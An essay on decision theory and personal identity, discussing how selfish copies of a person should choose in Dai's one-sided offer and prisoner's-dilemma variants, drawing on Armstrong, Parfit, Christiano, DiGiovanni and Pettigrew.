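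Armstrong's answer for the incubator was that people should act as if an earlier Beauty had made plans for them. DiGiovanni thinks this gets the justification wrong. Adopting a policy can make sense when you are in a position to benefit from it, but he observes that there was never a version of him who didn't yet know whether he would exist. Imagining an earlier Beauty may help us judge which rule is fair, but she can't have made any binding arrangement, because she didn't exist.

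### When both women get the offer

If the experimenter knocks on both doors, each woman can keep 1 unit or give 2 to the other. This is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by being selfish, but both do worse if both are selfish than if both cooperate. The table shows what one of them receives.

| | The other gives | The other keeps |
|---|---|---|
| She gives | 2 | 0 |
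| She keeps | 3 | 1 |

A causal decision theorist keeps, as with the £1 and £3 buttons. An evidential decision theorist who is certain that her copy will match her gives, even if she doesn't care about the other woman.

*Can you control the past* discusses a similar dilemma between an AI and its exact copy, and argues that only the two matching outcomes are possible. A commenter objects that only one outcome is possible, because the program is deterministic. If it is going to defect, any claim about what would happen if it cooperated starts from a contradiction. This objection would be decisive for somebody who had already worked out what the program does, but the woman who is deciding doesn't yet know what she will do. In the discussion of *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, its author describes a decision as a process that selects one's future behaviour while one is still uncertain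 what it will be. Until she has decided, she can reasonably consider both outcomes.

Learning their names needn't stop the women from cooperating, even if both are selfish. Whichever woman she is, she gets 2 if both give and 1 if both keep. The names matter only if they make her doubt that the other will choose as she does. Let *q* be the probability she assigns to their choices matching. Giving is worth 2*q*, and keeping is worth *q* + 3(1 − *q*), or 3 − 2*q*, so giving is better if *q* is above ¾.

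Dai's original case has no such solution, because nobody else makes a choice linked to the chooser's. She might reflect that the other woman would have given if the experimenter had knocked on her door instead, but he knocked only on the chooser's door.

Repeating the offer can restore a reason to give, even for a causal decision theorist. Suppose the experimenter returns repeatedly, picks a woman at random each time, and never announces a last visit. Each woman is willing to give until somebody keeps, after which both will always keep. Each future offer is worth 1 unit to the chooser if both go on giving and ½ unit if both keep. Keeping now gains her 1 unit but loses her ½ unit for each further offer she expects, so she should give if she expects more than two.

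### Theories that defeat themselves

In his lecture *Prudence, Morality, and the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1981), Derek Parfit called a theory *directly collectively self-defeating* if, when everyone successfully follows it, each person's aims, as the theory defines them, are worse achieved as a result than if nobody had followed it. Self-interest fits this definition when the experimenter knocks on both doors, because the two women both keep if they follow it, and get 1 unit each instead of 2.

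When he knocks on only one door, the woman who chooses gets 1 unit by following self-interest and would otherwise get nothing, so only the other woman is worse off. The choice defeats the egoist's aims only as she judged them before the knock, when she might have been either woman.

Parfit held that a plausible moral theory must never be directly collectively self-defeating. Budolfson (2024), in *Why Morality and Other Forms of Normativity are Sometimes Dramatically Directly Collectively Self-Defeating*, replies that every interesting form of normativity, including morality, is sometimes self-defeating in this way. If he is right, an egoist can't be refuted just by pointing to the unit that she and her copy each lost. She can say that self-interest is advice to one person, and that each woman did better by keeping than she would have by giving alone. Still, the two women could easily have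 had 2 units each, which gives them a practical reason to look for another way of deciding.

### Choosing to be linked

The decisions of exact copies are linked, whether or not the copies want them to be. Armstrong's anthropic decision theory extends the benefits of this link to people who are only similar. He first imagines a mystical brand, X, that compels anyone who wears it to cooperate with anyone else who wears it. A causal decision theorist wouldn't take the brand, but an ancestor of several agents would want all of them to have it.

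No such brand exists, but Armstrong thinks that a *self-confirming linking*, one that comes true whenever both agents believe it, can do the same job. In the double offer, "we will choose alike" is self-confirming because two women who believe it will both give. "We will choose differently" isn't, because two women who believe it will both keep, and so choose alike. An agent who follows anthropic decision theory accepts a self-confirming linking with anyone who would do the same, and picks the best option that the linking allows. Armstrong suggests that causal decision theorists also accept a linking, which is that the other person will act as if the two decisions were independent.

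He illustrates the theory with the coupon that pays £1 after tails. Suppose the people who can buy it all serve the same impersonal cause, but each has a 50% chance of liking the coupon's colour enough to value it at an extra 5p. Below about 67p and above about 72p, they can safely assume that they will decide alike. Between those prices the assumption could be false, because someone who likes the colour might buy while someone who doesn't would refuse.

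Someone who believes in linkings still has a problem if the two roles are unequal. Suppose both women are offered a choice between keeping 1 unit and giving a larger amount. Woman 1 can give only 2 units, while woman 2 can give 10.

| | Woman 1 gets | Woman 2 gets | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Both give | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Woman 1 gives, and woman 2 gives 3 times in 11 | 2.73 | 2.73 | 5.45 |

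Both women prefer either of the last two rows to the first, so either could be a self-confirming linking. Woman 1 will propose that both give. Woman 2 can object that woman 1 would then gain 9 while she herself would gain only 1. She might insist on equal shares, which wastes more than half of the total, or hold out for an even smaller chance of giving. If they can't agree on a linking, they may both keep.

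Armstrong leaves this problem open. He says his theory is incomplete without a fair, or at least agreed, way of dividing the gains, so he doesn't present this part of it as a requirement of rationality. Identical agents in identical positions avoid the problem, because neither can gain at the other's expense if they follow the same strategy. A shared past would also help. An egoist who didn't know which of the two women she would become would bind both to give, because she would expect 6 units if both give and 2.73 under equal shares.

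In Dai's single offer, the women can't divide the pleasure, so the only agreement that would help the other woman requires the chooser to give up her unit for nothing in return. If the units were pounds, the other woman could offer to give the chooser £1.50 of her £2, and both would be better off than if the chooser kept her £1. But once the other woman had the £2, she would have no selfish reason to pay, so they would need an enforceable contract.

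### Freeze, rewind or keep

The egoist could change what the chooser will want instead of controlling what she does. In *Where do selfish values come from?*, Dai considers this for an agent who starts out caring about everyone but stops caring about people as soon as their observations differ from hers. A designed agent of this kind would use its way of deciding to evaluate that same way of deciding. It would see that further changes in its values would interfere with achieving what it values now, so it would freeze its current values.

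Dai thinks people are different, because we judge ourselves by something less definite that we call philosophy. A person might decide that her values should never have narrowed, and try to return to her earlier ones. How far back she goes matters a great deal. Suppose the chooser has a third option, to give 3 units to a stranger.

| Values she acts on | Who counts | What she chooses |
|---|---|---|
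| Her present ones, after the knock | Herself | 1 unit for herself |
| Those from before the knock | Both copies | 2 units for the other copy |
| Those from before her first observation | Everyone | 3 units for the stranger |

If she rewinds all the way, she is no longer selfish. Dai's third possibility is that she keeps her inconsistent way of deciding, perhaps because she doesn't want too alien a mind.

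Whether an agent freezes her values or keeps her old ways, she makes the same choice today, but the two options differ if somebody copies her again tomorrow. If she has frozen her values, both new copies will go on caring about each other, and whichever gets an offer will give. If she has kept her old ways, the conflict starts again. Neither option helps the woman next door. For her, it matters whether the egoist froze her values before or after the knock.

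It is hard to say where rewinding should stop. In a later exchange about *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, Dai imagines someone who resolves to adopt the updateless view once he is sure it is correct, and to apply it from the standpoint he has today. He might then reflect that he would have made the same resolution at 15 if he had known about the theory, and wonder why he shouldn't act as if he had. The essay's author replied that an earlier self would have seen a mistake to correct, but that he doesn't see one from his current standpoint.

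Another commenter also objected to freezing, on the grounds that your future self will know more than you do and will probably describe any change as having discovered who it should be. The commenter asked whether you would want your ten-year-old self to have had the power to lock in your values. This is a good reason not to freeze everything, but it is weaker in Dai's case, because the chooser learns from the knock only which side of the wall she is on, and nothing about the value of her copy's pleasure.

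Armstrong expects few kinds of selfishness to be stable under this sort of reflection, because agents who can change their definition of selfishness will be motivated to do so. Caring equally about all one's copies is stable, as are many aims unrelated to oneself. His claim depends on what the agent expects to happen, since an egoist whose copies will never affect each other has nothing to gain by changing her definition.

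Rewriting its goals doesn't have to make an agent fair, either. If the egoist gives both copies the fixed goal of benefiting only the woman in Room 1, neither will ever want to change it, even though the woman in Room 2 gets nothing from it.

### Living with the inconsistency

The AI researcher Paul Christiano finds the same conflict in himself and doesn't regard it as an error. He imagines that a machine duplicates him at 7 a.m. and sends the copies to two cities. At 8 a.m. a bell will ring in one of the cities. Until then, neither copy cares which of them stubs his toe. Once a copy hears the bell, he strongly prefers that the other copy stub his toe.

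Christiano argues that his concern must have narrowed at some point, because before the duplication he knew he would have two successors and cared about both. This is his reply to the objection that he cared about himself all along and has just found out where he is. You could also say that his preferences stayed fixed while the meaning of "the real me" changed, but he thinks this comes to the same thing. In an interview with Robert Wiblin about decision theory, Christiano agreed that the dispute over updatelessness is largely semantic.

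He compares himself to a creature that tries to create beauty on Monday and happiness on Tuesday. The creature would like to prevent the change on Monday but has no special reason to go back to making art on Tuesday, and it isn't irrational on either day. Strotz took a similar view of people in "an intertemporal tussle", provided they take the prospect of it into account.

Christiano's preferences are inconsistent for only some of the things he wants. If he had money to spend on improving the world, he would still give up $1 so that his copy could have $2, because the copy would spend it just as well. The inconsistency arises with stubbed toes and, in Dai's example, with units of pleasure.

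An agent can accept the conflict as rational and still try to prevent it. Dai asked Christiano whether he would change himself so that his copies kept caring about each other. Christiano said he would if possible, though he wouldn't undo past changes. He argued that if your preferences are about to become either A or B at random, it is worth giving something up to have them become a suitable mixture of the two. For Dai's egoist, A is caring only about copy 1 and B is caring only about copy 2. An equal mixture makes the chooser give, which raises the egoist's expected payoff from half a unit to one.

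Christiano described this change as a way of making trades that benefit all of one's future selves. One reader disagreed, arguing that where both selves can gain, they will often cooperate anyway because their decisions are linked. The reader thought the change mostly adds a one-way transfer from the selves who happen to be able to help to the selves who happen to need it. Dai's case fits that description, since the chooser loses 1 unit and gets nothing back. Another reader compared locking in a future self's values to brainwashing somebody into agreement. The egoist can fairly answer both objections by pointing out that, before the knock, each copy is as likely to be the helper as the helped, so both copies would vote for the transfer.

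DiGiovanni, who also wrote *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, goes further and denies that the chooser has anything to justify. He draws on the philosopher Brian Hedden's idea of time-slice rationality, which treats a person at two different times as two separate decision-makers. The later one may have to cooperate with the earlier one, as she might with anyone, but she has no duty to complete a sequence of choices that she isn't making. On his view, she has nothing left to decide if the earlier self bound her to a choice, and otherwise she has no commitment to keep.

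DiGiovanni argues for this even when both selves share the same values and differ only in what they know. Joe Carlsmith had asked about the traveller whom a driver rescues from the desert. The traveller would gladly have rigged a bomb to blow off his own arm if he didn't pay, so Carlsmith asked why he shouldn't skip the bomb and just pay. DiGiovanni replies by supposing that your mother, who values your survival as much as you do, meets you and the driver in the city. The driver, who is frail and harmless, demands that she burn $5. She has no reason to do it, because you are already safe. The chooser has a stronger case for refusing, because her ranking of the outcomes now differs from the egoist's too.

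The usual criticism of inconsistent people, that they end up worse off by their own standards, is hard to apply to the chooser. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* discusses two principles from a book by the philosopher Arif Ahmed. One forbids an act that you know will leave you worse off than some alternative you can identify, and the other forbids a *sequence* of choices for the same reason. The man who loses 10p on his coupon whichever name he hears breaks the second principle. The chooser breaks neither, because she ends up with 1 unit and would otherwise have had none.

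A better reply to time-slice rationality is that if the chooser owes nothing to her earlier self, it is unclear why anyone should keep to a plan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* allows that inconsistency may be inevitable for someone so fragmented over time that she has no lasting concerns, but most people have such concerns and serve them badly if they keep changing course. DiGiovanni can answer that in everyday life, usually nothing relevant changes between forming an intention and acting on it, so the later self has her own reasons to carry on.

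A selfish chooser may find it awkward to rely on this answer. In Part Two of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) observes that, under self-interest, the difference between people is supremely important and the difference between times is unimportant. He argues that this leaves self-interest open to attack from both sides. If the chooser may ignore her neighbour because the neighbour isn't her, someone can ask why she shouldn't also ignore her own old age because it isn't happening now. If she may ignore her earlier plan because it belongs to another time, she has already begun to treat her past and present selves as separate people.

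Dai raised a different worry. Agents who can rewrite themselves will mostly choose to stop updating and to drop their indexical values, so almost every agent that ever exists may descend from one that did. If it is correct to keep such values, it seems strange that hardly any agent would. DiGiovanni replied that those agents had predecessors who bound them, whereas he had none. He accepts that the prevalence of such agents shows that binding one's successors is useful, but argues that it doesn't give an unbound person a reason to act as if she were bound.

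### Giving each self a vote

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, looks for a middle way between obeying the earlier self and ignoring her. In one of his examples, Fernando's pension scheme offers to send 10% of his pension to effective charities once he retires. If he opts in, he can't opt out later. He likes the idea now but knows that, once retired, he will prefer to leave the money to his children. Pettigrew proposes that people in such situations should take a weighted average of the values of their past, present and future selves.

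Suppose the chooser gives a weight of *w* to the woman she was before the copying and 1 − *w* to herself. If the earlier woman averaged over her copies, Keep was worth ½ to her and Give was worth 1. The combined values are then

- Keep: (1 − *w*) × 1 + *w* × ½ = 1 − ½*w*
- Give: (1 − *w*) × 0 + *w* × 1 = *w*

so the chooser should give if *w* is above ⅔. But if the earlier woman added up what her copies would get, Keep was worth 1 to her and Give was worth 2. The combined values become 1 and 2*w*, and a weight above ½ is enough. With *w* = 0.6, the answer depends on which scale we use for the earlier woman, although she ranked the options in the same way on both. Pettigrew devotes a chapter to whether we can compare utilities between selves at all.

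The method also requires deciding whose values to include. Pettigrew's selves come one after another in a single life, but the other copy, the woman next door, is alive now and shares the chooser's past. If she counts as one of the chooser's selves, and the earlier woman, the chooser and the other copy each get a weight of ⅓, Keep is worth (½ + 1 + 0)/3 = 0.5 and Give is worth (1 + 0 + 2)/3 = 1. If she doesn't count and the other two get equal weights, Keep is worth 0.75 and Give is worth 0.5.
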